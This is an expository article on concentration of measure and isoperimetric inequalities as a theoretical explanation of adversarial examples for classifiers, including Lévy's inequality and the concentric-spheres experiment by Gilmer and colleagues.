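# Isoperimetric inequalities and adversarial examples on spheres, hypercubes and other concentrated spaces

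## What the theorems claim and the terms they use

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each input, such as the name of an object to a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers first found this problem in neural networks in 2013 and have since proposed many defences. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) listed many defences that newer attacks had soon broken, and asked whether some attacks are impossible to prevent.

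Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, described the puzzle using the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong and the average distance from a random input to the nearest such error. Both are small for good image classifiers, which is odd because a typical input ought to lie far from rare errors. Many explanations attribute this to a flaw in the classifier, such as a network behaving too much like a linear function.

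This explanation of adversarial examples assumes no flaw in the classifier except that it makes some errors. In many high-dimensional spaces, every set with non-negligible probability lies close to almost every point. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs in such a space, nearly all inputs have an error nearby, whatever the classifier's design and however its errors are arranged. Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure. They often prove it with isoperimetric inequalities, which identify the sets that grow least when a margin is added around them, or bound that growth.

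The proofs cover mathematically defined distributions, such as random points on a sphere or random strings of bits. Whether photographs behave the same way has to be tested empirically, and the evidence so far is mostly against it. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, estimated the concentration of several image benchmarks and concluded that it is not the main cause of classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples on them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whether the geometry explains adversarial examples in practice: "likely not by itself".

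### Errors, expansions and distances

The theorems need a set of possible inputs, a distance d between any two of them, and a probability distribution μ from which inputs come. Together these make up a metric probability space. Write c(x) for the true label of an input x and f(x) for the label that the classifier gives it. The error region E is the set of inputs where the two differ:

E = {x : f(x) ≠ c(x)}.

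The probability of E, written μ(E), is the ordinary error rate. The b-expansion of E, written E_b, contains every point within distance b of E. An attacker who can move an input by at most b can produce an error exactly when the input lies in E_b. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) therefore define the adversarial risk at distance b as μ(E_b), which equals the error rate when b = 0.

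This definition depends on f only through the set E, so a lower bound on μ(E_b) that holds for every set of a given probability also holds for every classifier with that error rate, however it was built or trained. Isoperimetric inequalities provide such bounds. By the classical one, the ball has the smallest surface area of all bodies with a given volume. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, prefers an equivalent form in which the ball has the smallest t-expansion of all bodies with a given volume, for every t. This form also makes sense in spaces with no notion of surface area, and it is useful for large t as well as small.

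The concentration function summarises a whole space in one curve. For each b it gives the largest probability that can remain outside the b-expansion of a set of probability at least one half:

α(b) = 1 − inf {μ(A_b) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2}.

A space is concentrated if α(b) gets close to zero while b is still small compared with the typical distance between two points. The error region E of a useful classifier has probability far below one half, so Mahloujifar and colleagues use a two-step argument that expands E first to half of the space and then to almost all of it.

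A circle is an example of a space without concentration. Suppose that points are drawn at random from a circle of radius 1, that distance is measured along the circumference, and that a classifier errs on a single arc with 1% of the probability. A 0.2-expansion adds 0.2 at each end of the arc, or 0.4 out of a circumference of 6.28, so the adversarial risk at 0.2 is about 7.4%. The average distance to the nearest error is about 1.5. The same expansion increases a half circle from 50% to about 56.4%, and no other set of that probability grows less, so the concentration function α(0.2) is about 0.436. For the sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the bound that Talagrand quotes puts α(0.2) below 0.00003.

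If the same 1% of the circle is split into sixteen evenly spaced pieces, every point lies within 0.2 of an error. A classifier on the circle can avoid this by keeping its errors together, but in a concentrated space no arrangement of the errors prevents it.

Results also depend on how one measures a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any coordinate, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The Hamming distance, also called the L0 distance, counts the coordinates that differ. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a change of 0.1 in L-infinity, 2.8 in L2, 78.4 in L1 and 784 in Hamming distance. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in all four. A bound of "at most 3" therefore means little without the measure it uses. On a sphere, some papers use the straight-line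 distance between two points and others use the geodesic distance, which is measured along the surface and is somewhat longer.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Adversarial risk as defined above counts a changed input x' as a success for the attacker if the classifier is wrong about x'. Much of the literature uses a different test. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what each compares with f(x'):

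- error region: f(x') ≠ c(x'), so the classifier is wrong about the changed input;
- prediction change: f(x') ≠ f(x), so the classifier's answer differs from its answer on the original;
- corrupted instance: f(x') ≠ c(x), so the classifier's answer differs from the true label of the original.

A two-bit example shows how they differ. The true label is 1 exactly when the first bit is 1, and the classifier outputs 1 exactly when both bits are 1, so its error region is the single string 10. The table shows what happens when an attacker flips one bit.

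| Original x | Changed x' | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 00 | 10 | yes | no | no |
| 11 | 01 | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | 11 | no | yes | no |
| 10 | 00 | no | no | yes |

When the input changes from 11 to 01, the true label changes and the classifier's prediction correctly changes with it, yet this is an attack under two of the definitions. When the input changes from 00 to 10, the prediction should change but does not, so this is an attack only under the error-region definition.

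All three definitions agree in the first row, where the classifier is right about the original, f(x) = c(x), and the change preserves the true label, c(x') = c(x). They then all compare against the same label. If only c(x') = c(x) holds, the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions still coincide. Both conditions nearly always hold for an accurate image classifier and changes that people cannot see, so practical work can often ignore the differences between the definitions.

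The gap can be large in other settings. Diochnos and colleagues studied monotone conjunctions, rules that output 1 exactly when certain chosen bits are all 1. Suppose that the true rule checks 7 bits and the classifier checks the same 7 and another 23. On random strings the classifier is wrong less than 1% of the time, because the true rule outputs 1 on only one string in 128. To reach an error, an attacker turns the zeros among the 7 shared bits into ones, which takes about 3.5 flips on average. To change the classifier's prediction, the attacker usually has to do the same with all 30 bits, which takes about 15 flips. Measuring robustness by prediction change would therefore overstate the distance to an error by a factor of more than four. Diochnos and colleagues found that FIND-S, a standard algorithm for learning such rules, produces conjunctions with too many bits, like this one, for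 a large set of true rules.

If the classifier learns the 7-bit rule exactly, it makes no errors, so its error-region risk is zero at every distance. About 3.5 flips on average still change its prediction, but the new prediction is correct because the true label changes too. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason, and it is the default from here on.

### Error-region theorems and class-region theorems

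The choice of definition shapes what a theorem can prove, and the results on concentrated spaces take two forms.

An error-region theorem applies to a classifier that makes some mistakes. If μ(E) is at least some positive amount, then μ(E_b) is close to 1 for a small b. Gilmer and colleagues proved a theorem of this form for the sphere, Diochnos and colleagues for bit strings, and Mahloujifar and colleagues for concentrated spaces in general. These theorems give no bound for a perfect classifier, because its error region is empty and stays empty however far one expands it. The sphere theorem bounds the distance to an error in terms of the error rate, which must be above zero, although *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering even an optimal classifier. One network that Gilmer and colleagues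 trained on the sphere data reached a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples.

A class-region theorem starts from the set R of all inputs to which the classifier gives one particular label. With two or more labels, at least one such region fills no more than half of the space. Shafahi and colleagues apply the isoperimetric inequality to everything outside that region:

1. The complement of R fills at least half of the space, so its b-expansion leaves out a volume of at most α(b), where α is the concentration function for the uniform distribution.
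2. An input of this class is safe only if it lies in R and farther than b from the complement. The safe inputs therefore fit into that leftover volume.
3. Let U be the density bound of the class, the highest value of its probability density relative to the uniform density. The safe inputs then have a probability of at most U·α(b).

So with probability at least 1 − U·α(b), a random input from the class is either misclassified or within distance b of a point that the classifier labels differently. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier's errors, so it applies to every classifier, including a perfect one. If α(b) is one in a million and U is 1,000, at most one input in a thousand is both correctly classified and more than b from any point with a different label.

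This wider scope has two drawbacks. The first is that the guarantee depends on U, the bound on class density. If a class is concentrated in a tiny part of the space, U is enormous and the guarantee can vanish. The second comes from the definition Shafahi and colleagues use, which compares the new label with the class from which x came. This is the corrupted-instance test. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues classify it as prediction change, but the two are the same for inputs that the classifier gets right.) If f agrees with c everywhere, the nearby point with another label does belong to another class. For such a classifier, the theorem describes a property of the task, namely that the true classes lie so close together that a small step leads from one to the other. It is evidence of a defect in the classifier only where small steps leave the true label unchanged.

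Mahloujifar and colleagues also prove a prediction-change version that doesn't need density bounds, because it measures the regions by the probability of the data instead of by volume. If the data distribution is concentrated and no single label has nearly all of the probability, then almost every input has a nearby point with a different prediction. Concentration is again a condition on the data, which a proof about the classifier cannot establish.

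### From Lévy to the papers of 2018

The mathematics is much older than the question about classifiers. Mahloujifar and colleagues credit Paul Lévy with first noticing, in a 1951 book, that the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere implies that high-dimensional spheres are concentrated. Lawrence Harper found the counterpart for bit strings in 1966. Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson, and independently Christer Borell, proved the counterpart for Gaussian distributions in the mid-1970s.

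Vitali Milman developed these separate facts into a field of study. In 1971 he used concentration on the sphere to give a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem, that every high-dimensional convex body has slices that are almost round. Guédon and Prochno (2024), in *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*, describe how he made the idea of concentration widely known during that decade. They also give the other common form of the idea, that a function that changes slowly from point to point is nearly constant on almost all of a high-dimensional sphere.

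Michel Talagrand extended the theory to product spaces, in which an input consists of many independent parts. One can apply his inequalities without knowing which sets expand least, which is useful because those sets are unknown in many spaces and hard to guess from everyday geometry. Talagrand remarked that our intuition works only up to three dimensions. He received the Abel Prize in 2024, in part for this work.

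The applications to classifiers all appeared within a year. In January 2018, Gilmer and colleagues used an isoperimetric inequality from 1977 to relate the error rate on a sphere to the distance from the nearest error. A month later, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, studied data that a smooth generative model produces from Gaussian noise and used the prediction-change definition. Shafahi and colleagues proved their class-region theorems for the sphere and the cube, and Diochnos and colleagues applied Harper's theorem to bit strings. Mahloujifar and colleagues then showed that such bounds follow from the concentration function alone. Their bounds have worse constants than those from exact isoperimetric inequalities, but they cover spaces for which no such inequality is known, including the space of training sets.

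## Lévy's inequality for points on a sphere

The sphere is the oldest example of a concentrated space, and most calculations on it need only trigonometry and the normal distribution. This section considers points drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, which is the set of all points whose squared coordinates add up to 1. A cap is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut, or equivalently all points within some distance of a pole, like the Arctic on a globe. A half sphere is also a cap.

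Lévy's isoperimetric inequality compares any set A with a cap C of the same probability. For every distance t, measured along the surface,

μ(A_t) ≥ μ(C_t).

Caps therefore have the smallest expansions. If a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere, the most points are far from an error when the errors form a single round cap. The share of points far from that cap is therefore an upper bound for every classifier with the same error rate.

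### Why caps expand least

One proof turns an arbitrary set A into a cap by small rearrangements that never enlarge its expansion. Each rearrangement uses a mirror plane through the centre of the sphere, which pairs each point x on the side of a chosen pole with its reflection x' on the other side. Wherever A contains x' but not x, x replaces x', and all other pairs stay as they are. The probability of A stays the same because reflections preserve area. Two points on the same side of the mirror are at least as close to each other as either is to the other's reflection, so moving points to one side makes their neighbourhoods overlap more and the expansion cannot grow.

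Suppose A consists of two small caps at opposite ends of the sphere. Reflecting one of them in a suitable mirror places it next to the other, and a margin around the joined piece covers less than two separate margins. This operation, called two-point symmetrisation, leaves a cap around the chosen pole unchanged, and repeating it with many mirrors brings any set as close as one likes to the cap of equal probability. Benyamini used it to prove the spherical inequality, and *Stability of the isodiametric problem on the sphere* (2022) reproduces a key lemma of the proof.

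Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, gives a shorter proof of concentration that doesn't identify the best sets. It uses the Brunn–Minkowski inequality of 1887, which implies that the set of midpoints between two solid bodies has at least the geometric mean of their volumes. One version of the argument follows.

1. Let A hold at least half of the sphere, and let B contain the points farther than t from A in a straight line, with t at most √2. Join the points of each set to the centre, so that both become solid cones.
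2. Every midpoint between the two cones lies within √(1 − t²/4) of the centre. The midpoints therefore fill at most a share (1 − t²/4)^(n/2) of the solid ball.
3. By Brunn–Minkowski, √(μ(A)·μ(B)) is at most that share. Since μ(A) is at least one half, μ(B) is at most 2·exp(−nt²/4).

This already shows that the leftover probability shrinks exponentially with dimension, but the constants are worse than those that come from caps.

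### Nearly everything lies near the equator

To calculate with caps, slice the sphere by latitude, the angle θ above the equator. The points at latitude θ form a smaller sphere of radius cos θ, which is a circle when n = 3. Its size is proportional to cos^(n−2) θ. The share of the sphere at latitudes above t is therefore

∫ₜ^(π/2) cos^(n−2) θ dθ ÷ (2 ∫₀^(π/2) cos^(n−2) θ dθ).

On an ordinary globe the exponent of the cosine of the latitude is 1, so the circle at latitude 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) is 99.5% as long as the equator. In 500 dimensions the exponent is 498, and the slice at latitude 0.1 has only 8% of the equator's size. At latitude 0.2 it has 0.004%. The band within 0.1 radians of the equator covers 10% of a globe and about 97% of the sphere in 500 dimensions.

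Because cos θ is at most exp(−θ²/2), the integrand lies below a bell curve whose width is about 1/√n. Andrews (2010), in *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry*, uses this comparison to bound the size of a cap. In notes from the same lecture course, Kavruk (2010) proves that on a sphere of radius √n, the distribution of a single coordinate approaches the standard normal distribution as n grows. On the sphere of radius 1, a coordinate is therefore roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, as expected when the squares of the n coordinates add up to 1.

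The choice of pole was arbitrary, so nearly all of the sphere lies near any given equator. If one point is taken as the pole and another is drawn at random, the second almost certainly lies near the first one's equator. The two points are then nearly at right angles, and the straight-line distance between them is about √2 (1.41). When Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points in 500 dimensions, even the closest pair was 1.25 apart.

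### The constants in the bound

The most cited quantitative form comes from a 1986 book by Vitali Milman and Gideon Schechtman. For a set A with probability at least one half on the sphere in n dimensions,

μ(A_t) ≥ 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−2)t²/2).

Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal Constants in Concentration Inequalities on the Sphere*, object to two features of this bound. The exponent falls short of the dimension by two, which the book's notation hides by giving the surrounding space n + 2 dimensions. The factor √(π/8), about 0.627, is also too large. At t = 0 the bound guarantees only 37% of the sphere, although A already has half. They proved that for n of at least 3,

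μ(A_t) ≥ 1 − ½·exp(−nt²/2).

Their proof starts with the half sphere, since no other set of probability one half expands less. Its expansion leaves out a cap whose share of the sphere is the cosine integral above. Let q_n(t) be twice that share multiplied by exp(nt²/2), so the theorem becomes q_n(t) ≤ 1. They show that q_(n+2)(t) is never larger than q_n(t), which again reduces to cos t ≤ exp(−t²/2). That leaves n = 3 and n = 4, which they check numerically. On a circle, where the exact value is ½ + t/π, the formula narrowly fails for t between about 1.06 and 1.19.

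The table gives the fraction of the sphere in 500 dimensions that lies outside the expansion of a half sphere, and the two upper bounds on that fraction.

| t | 1986 bound | 2024 bound | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 33.6% | 26.8% | 13.2% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.0030% | 0.0023% | 0.0004% |

Sharper formulas exist, but Aubrun and colleagues chose theirs as a compromise between accuracy and simplicity. All these bounds use distance along the surface, but they also hold for straight-line distance because it is never longer.

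Shafahi and colleagues print the classical bound with n − 1 in the exponent, which is slightly stronger than what Milman and Schechtman's form gives. The discrepancy does no harm, because the 2024 theorem implies the n − 1 version for every n of at least 3. With this bound as the concentration function, their class-region theorem guarantees a misclassification or a different label within t with probability at least

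1 − U·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)t²/2).

For n = 500 and a density bound U of 1,000, this probability reaches about 99% at t = 0.21. If U is one million, that distance rises only to 0.27, because it depends on the logarithm of U.

### How far away the nearest error is

Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, and that its errors form a cap around the north pole, made up of the points whose first coordinate exceeds some height h. The first coordinate of a random point is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 with probability 1%, so h is about 2.33/√500, or 0.10. The cap therefore reaches almost to the equator, even though it covers only 1% of the sphere.

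Half of all points are north of the equator, so the median point is on the equator, about 0.10 from the nearest error. The matching cap around the south pole contains 1% of points, so the other 99% have an error within 0.21. By Lévy's inequality, no other arrangement of the errors makes these distances larger. Two random points, by comparison, are about 1.41 apart.

The general formula for the median distance is Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n, where μ(E) is the error rate. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance is at most of this order. Their proof sketch contains an extra factor of √2, which doesn't affect the theorem because it is stated only up to a constant factor. When they measured the distances from a million random points to actual caps, the results closely matched the formula without the √2.

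The next table gives the same calculation in other dimensions, using straight-line distances. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values, and an image in the larger ImageNet collection has 150,528 at a common resolution. The figures are for random points on spheres of those dimensions, not for the photographs.

| Dimension | Median distance, 1% error | Distance covering 99% of points, 1% error | Median distance, one error in a million |
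|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.96 | 1.41 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

In three dimensions, most points are far from any error if a classifier's errors are grouped around one pole. In 150,528 dimensions, the same arrangement puts the median point 0.006 from an error, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. Greater accuracy increases the median distance slowly. In 500 dimensions, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles it.

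The exact shape of the cap affects these numbers somewhat. With only the 2024 bound, each of the argument's two steps would contribute 0.125, for a total of 0.25 instead of 0.21.

Lévy's inequality guarantees that a typical point has some error nearby but doesn't bound how much of the neighbourhood is in error. *An Isoperimetric Result on High-Dimensional Spheres* (2018) gives a lower bound. It compares the error region with a single cap of the same size whose pole is at a right angle to a random point. If a second cap, centred on the random point, is slightly larger than it needs to be to reach the first, then in high enough dimension it almost always contains at least about as much of the error region as of the first cap. Scattering the errors therefore can't make them much rarer around a typical point than they would be if they formed a single cap.

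### Why random steps miss the errors

An attacker at the equator can reach the error cap by moving 0.10 straight towards the pole, but a random step of the same length almost never gets there. Only the component towards the pole brings the point closer to the cap. That component is the step's length times one coordinate of a random unit vector, which is typically about 1/√n in size. In 500 dimensions, a random step of 0.10 typically moves the point 0.005 towards the cap or away from it, and the rest of the movement is spread over the 498 other directions along the surface.

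Doubling the length of the step hardly helps. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered an input at distance ε from a flat decision boundary and a random point in a ball of radius δ around that input. They proved that the random point lies across the boundary with probability at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For n = 500 and δ = 2ε, this is less than one in 10³¹. On the sphere, a random step from the equator must go a quarter of the way round to have a 1% chance of landing in the error cap. A step that long ends at what is in effect a fresh random point, and 1% of random points are errors.

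Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, gave an early proof of this gap for linear classifiers, which have a flat boundary. They showed that in n dimensions, the largest radius at which at most 1% of random perturbations change the prediction is greater than the distance to the boundary by a factor proportional to √n. For 2,500 dimensions, they bounded the factor between 15 and 34. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to length 1. The smallest perturbation that changed its answer had an average length of 0.08, while random perturbations had to be about 0.97 long.

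Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study attacks between random noise and the worst case. The attacker chooses the best change within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. For flat boundaries and large enough m, this change must be about √(n/m) times as long as the smallest possible one. If m is 1% of n, the attacker therefore needs a change only about ten times the minimum length, which may still be too small to see.

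Their result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest balls that fit against the boundary on either side. For a single random direction, this radius must exceed 5n times the distance from the input to the boundary. The condition is this strict because a random step must be about √n times that distance to cross the boundary, and even a gentle bend matters over that length. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived similar estimates for other kinds of random noise and found that these estimates predicted the behaviour of deep image networks well.

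Conversely, by the same geometry, a small failure rate under random noise implies a nearby worst-case error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with a linear classifier and noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. If the classifier fails on 1% of noisy copies of an image, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original. The noise has a typical length of 0.17 in three dimensions, but 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. The researchers also measured the failure rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error for neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most test images, the nearest error they could find was at about the distance expected for a flat boundary with the same failure rate.

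Sutton and colleagues' experiments fit a flat decision boundary less well. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and a worst-case attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They drew 2,000 random perturbations around each of these vulnerable images. When the perturbations were up to twice as large as the successful attack, at least one of them changed the label for 0.17% of the images. At five times the size the share was 2.6%, and at ten times it was 41% (all figures are medians over pairs of classes). For a flat boundary, their theorem limits the share at ten times the size to about 0.02%. Either the boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack often missed the nearest error and so overstated its distance. Random perturbations were still far less effective than worst-case ones, and a test with moderate random noise would have missed nearly all of the vulnerable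 images.

The two groups disagree on whether training with random noise helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the nearest errors farther away on average, though less than adversarial training, in which the network learns from worst-case changes. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, training with noise barely reduced vulnerability and made the networks much less accurate.

### Tolerating most perturbations but not all

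Random steps rarely find the errors, so it is much easier for a classifier to withstand most perturbations than all of them. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) define a classifier as robust at an input if it is right for all but a fraction ρ of the perturbations up to a given size. With ρ = 0, this is essentially ordinary worst-case robustness.

They analysed linear classifiers on two classes of Gaussian data with opposite means, under perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε. For any fixed ρ > 0, the best robust classifier's failure rate exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error rate by order 1/√n, which vanishes in high dimension. The excess does not vanish when ρ = 0.

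This again follows from the cap calculation. A flat decision boundary near an input cuts a cap off the ball of perturbations, and the classifier is allowed to misclassify that cap if it makes up at most a fraction ρ of the ball. Robey's thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), which restates the result, puts the boundary of the largest allowed cap at about ε·Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√n from the centre. An input therefore only has to be that far from the boundary, instead of ε.

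Take n = 3,072, ε = 1 and ρ = 1%, with equally common classes whose means are each 2 standard deviations from the midpoint. The best classifier errs on 2.3% of unperturbed inputs. It fails on 15.9% if it has to withstand every perturbation, but on only 2.5% if it has to withstand 99% of them, because the required distance drops from 1 to 0.042.

The theorem covers only this simple setting, but Robey and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 when perturbations could change each colour value by up to 8/255. A network they trained to tolerate most perturbations classified 93.8% of unaltered images correctly and withstood at least 99% of random perturbations on 88.6% of images. The figures for a standard adversarially trained network were 84.4% and 82.3%. Under a worst-case attack, however, the adversarially trained network was 47.1% accurate, compared with 0.7% for the other network.

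## The concentric spheres experiment

Lévy's inequality limits how far a typical point can be from the nearest error. A trained network's errors could be much closer than that limit, and on an easy enough task it might make no errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues, then at Google Brain, designed a dataset that let them check both possibilities. They first presented it at a 2018 workshop under the title *Adversarial Spheres*.

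### Two spheres and an attack that stays on them

Every input is a point in n dimensions whose distance from the origin is either 1 or 1.3, with equal probability. The task is to tell which distance it is. To draw a point, one samples a vector of n independent standard normal numbers, divides it by its length and, for the outer sphere, multiplies it by 1.3. Most of the experiments use 500 dimensions. The choice of 1.3 was arbitrary.

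One line of code can classify every input correctly by checking whether its norm is above or below 1.15. No input is ambiguous, so any errors must come from the network or its training.

The boundary at 1.15 is only 0.15 from each sphere, and an attacker who could move a point in any direction would cross it from every input. But a point of length 1.15 belongs to neither sphere and has no true label. Gilmer and colleagues ruled out such cases with what they call the manifold attack, which searches only along the sphere:

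1. Start from a random data point x.
2. Take a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.
3. Rescale the result to the length of x, which puts it back on its sphere.
4. Repeat up to 1,000 times, and stop at the first point that the network misclassifies.

The changed point is as probable as the original and has the same true label. If the network classified the original correctly, all three definitions of an adversarial example therefore agree about the changed point. Several defences in 2018 relied on the assumption that adversarial examples lie outside the region where real data occur, and the experiment tested this assumption directly.

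Finding the nearest error is computationally intractable in general, and the attack may stop at one farther away, so the distances below tend to be overestimates.

### No errors in 20 million tests

The first network was a standard one with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each (a ReLU unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise). Gilmer and colleagues trained it for a million steps with 50 new points at each step, or 50 million in all. They then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors.

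The manifold attack still found errors. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it reached errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

These figures are consistent with the theorem. At an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance to an error can be at most about 5.2/√500, or 0.23. The network's average is 0.18, so its errors are closer than the theorem requires. If they formed a single cap at that average distance, the cap would contain about 3 in every 100,000 points of the inner sphere, and the test would have found nearly 300 errors. The true error rate may also be far below one in ten million, in which case the limit is higher than 0.23 and the gap is larger.

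Gilmer and colleagues also plotted the network's decisions on flat slices through the origin, which cut the two spheres in two concentric circles. On a slice in random directions, the decision boundary was close to the ideal circle midway between them. On a slice that contained one worst-case error, the boundary bulged outwards, and the network confidently assigned some points more than 2 from the origin to the inner sphere. On a slice through two such errors at right angles, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. A circle has no volume in 500 dimensions, so the network can misclassify all of it and still have a tiny error rate.

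The number of dimensions made a large difference. In two dimensions, the same kind of network made no errors on the circles after training on only 100 points. The researchers repeated the full training in 10 to 100 dimensions, in steps of 10, attacking from 100 random points each time. Below 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors. The average distance levelled off at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and at 0.18 in 500.

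A failed attack doesn't prove that there are no errors, because they may be very rare. At 100 dimensions, if 0.7 is the true average distance, Lévy's inequality puts the error rate below one in a trillion. Random testing could not distinguish such a network from a perfect one.

### The quadratic network

To see how a network can be almost perfect and still have errors near every point, Gilmer and colleagues then studied a simpler network whose error region they could describe exactly. This quadratic network has one hidden layer, in which each unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The output is w times the total of these squares, plus a negative constant b. If the output is positive, the network assigns the input to the outer sphere.

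A total of squared weighted sums becomes simple in suitably rotated coordinates z₁, …, zₙ, where it has the form Σ sᵢ²zᵢ². Dividing the output by −b and writing αᵢ = w·sᵢ²/(−b) gives the decision boundary

Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1.

The decision boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, and the distance from its centre to its surface along the i-th axis is 1/√αᵢ. The network classifies every point correctly only if the whole ellipsoid fits between the two spheres, so every αᵢ must lie between 1/R² and 1, where R is the outer radius. For R = 1.3, the range is 0.592 to 1. A single coefficient above 1 causes errors on the inner sphere, and one below 0.592 causes errors on the outer sphere.

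With 1,000 hidden units and 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the permitted range, giving the perfect solution mentioned earlier. With a fixed training set of one million points, the network again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were outside that range. A general ellipsoid in 500 dimensions has 125,250 adjustable parameters, so a million points provide only about eight per parameter.

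The error rate of such a network is too small to measure by sampling, but one can estimate it from the coefficients. The following argument gives the estimate for the inner sphere.

1. Write a random point as z = u/‖u‖, where u₁, …, uₙ are independent standard normal numbers.
2. The network is wrong if Σ αᵢzᵢ² > 1. Multiplying both sides by ‖u‖² turns this into Σ (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0.
3. Each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2. The sum therefore has mean m = Σ (αᵢ − 1) and variance σ² = 2 Σ (αᵢ − 1)².
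4. With many dimensions, the sum is approximately normal, so the error rate is about 1 − Φ(−m/σ).

For an accurate network, m is far below zero and the estimate is tiny. The formula in the paper's main text mistakenly omits the minus sign and uses the variance instead of the standard deviation. As printed, it would give an accurate network an error rate close to 1. The appendix has the correct derivation.

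Suppose that 250 of the coefficients are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5, so all 500 are outside the permitted range. Then m = −100 and σ is about 11.4, which gives an estimated error rate of about 10⁻¹⁸ on the inner sphere. The same reasoning gives about 10⁻¹⁹ on the outer sphere. The coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out for a typical point, because its squared length is spread almost evenly over the 500 axes.

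An attacker can upset this balance by shifting squared length from the other coordinates into the first 250. The network misclassifies a point on the inner sphere once those 250 coordinates hold more than five sixths of its squared length. Reaching that threshold from a typical point takes a move of about 0.36, roughly a quarter of the distance between two random points. The exact probability that a random point exceeds the threshold in this example is about 5 × 10⁻³⁴, which shows how crude the normal approximation is so far from the mean. Gilmer and colleagues accepted this inaccuracy because they needed only a simple formula that shows the effect.

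The paper gives two sets of figures for the network trained on a million points. According to the main text, 325 of its 500 coefficients were wrong and its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. The caption to the histogram of the coefficients gives 394 wrong and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, and a later passage repeats that error rate and rounds the share of wrong coefficients to 80%. The two sets may come from different training runs. In both, well over half of the coefficients are wrong, but errors are too rare for any feasible random test to find.

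Further training can even destroy a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network with all its coefficients in the permitted range and then trained it. Its average loss on test points fell, but its worst-case loss rose quickly, and within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, and moving some coefficients out of range can increase that confidence.

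A network can also be accurate while ignoring much of its input. In 2,000 dimensions, a classifier could use only the first 1,000 coordinates. Their squares sum to about 0.5 on the inner sphere and 0.845 on the outer one, with standard deviations of only 0.016 and 0.027, so a threshold between the two is almost always right. Gilmer and colleagues found something similar with a quadratic network that had 1,000 hidden units in 2,000 dimensions, half the number needed for a perfect boundary. At least 1,000 of its coefficients had to be zero, so it was bound to misclassify outer points along the corresponding axes. Its estimated error rates were still only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer.

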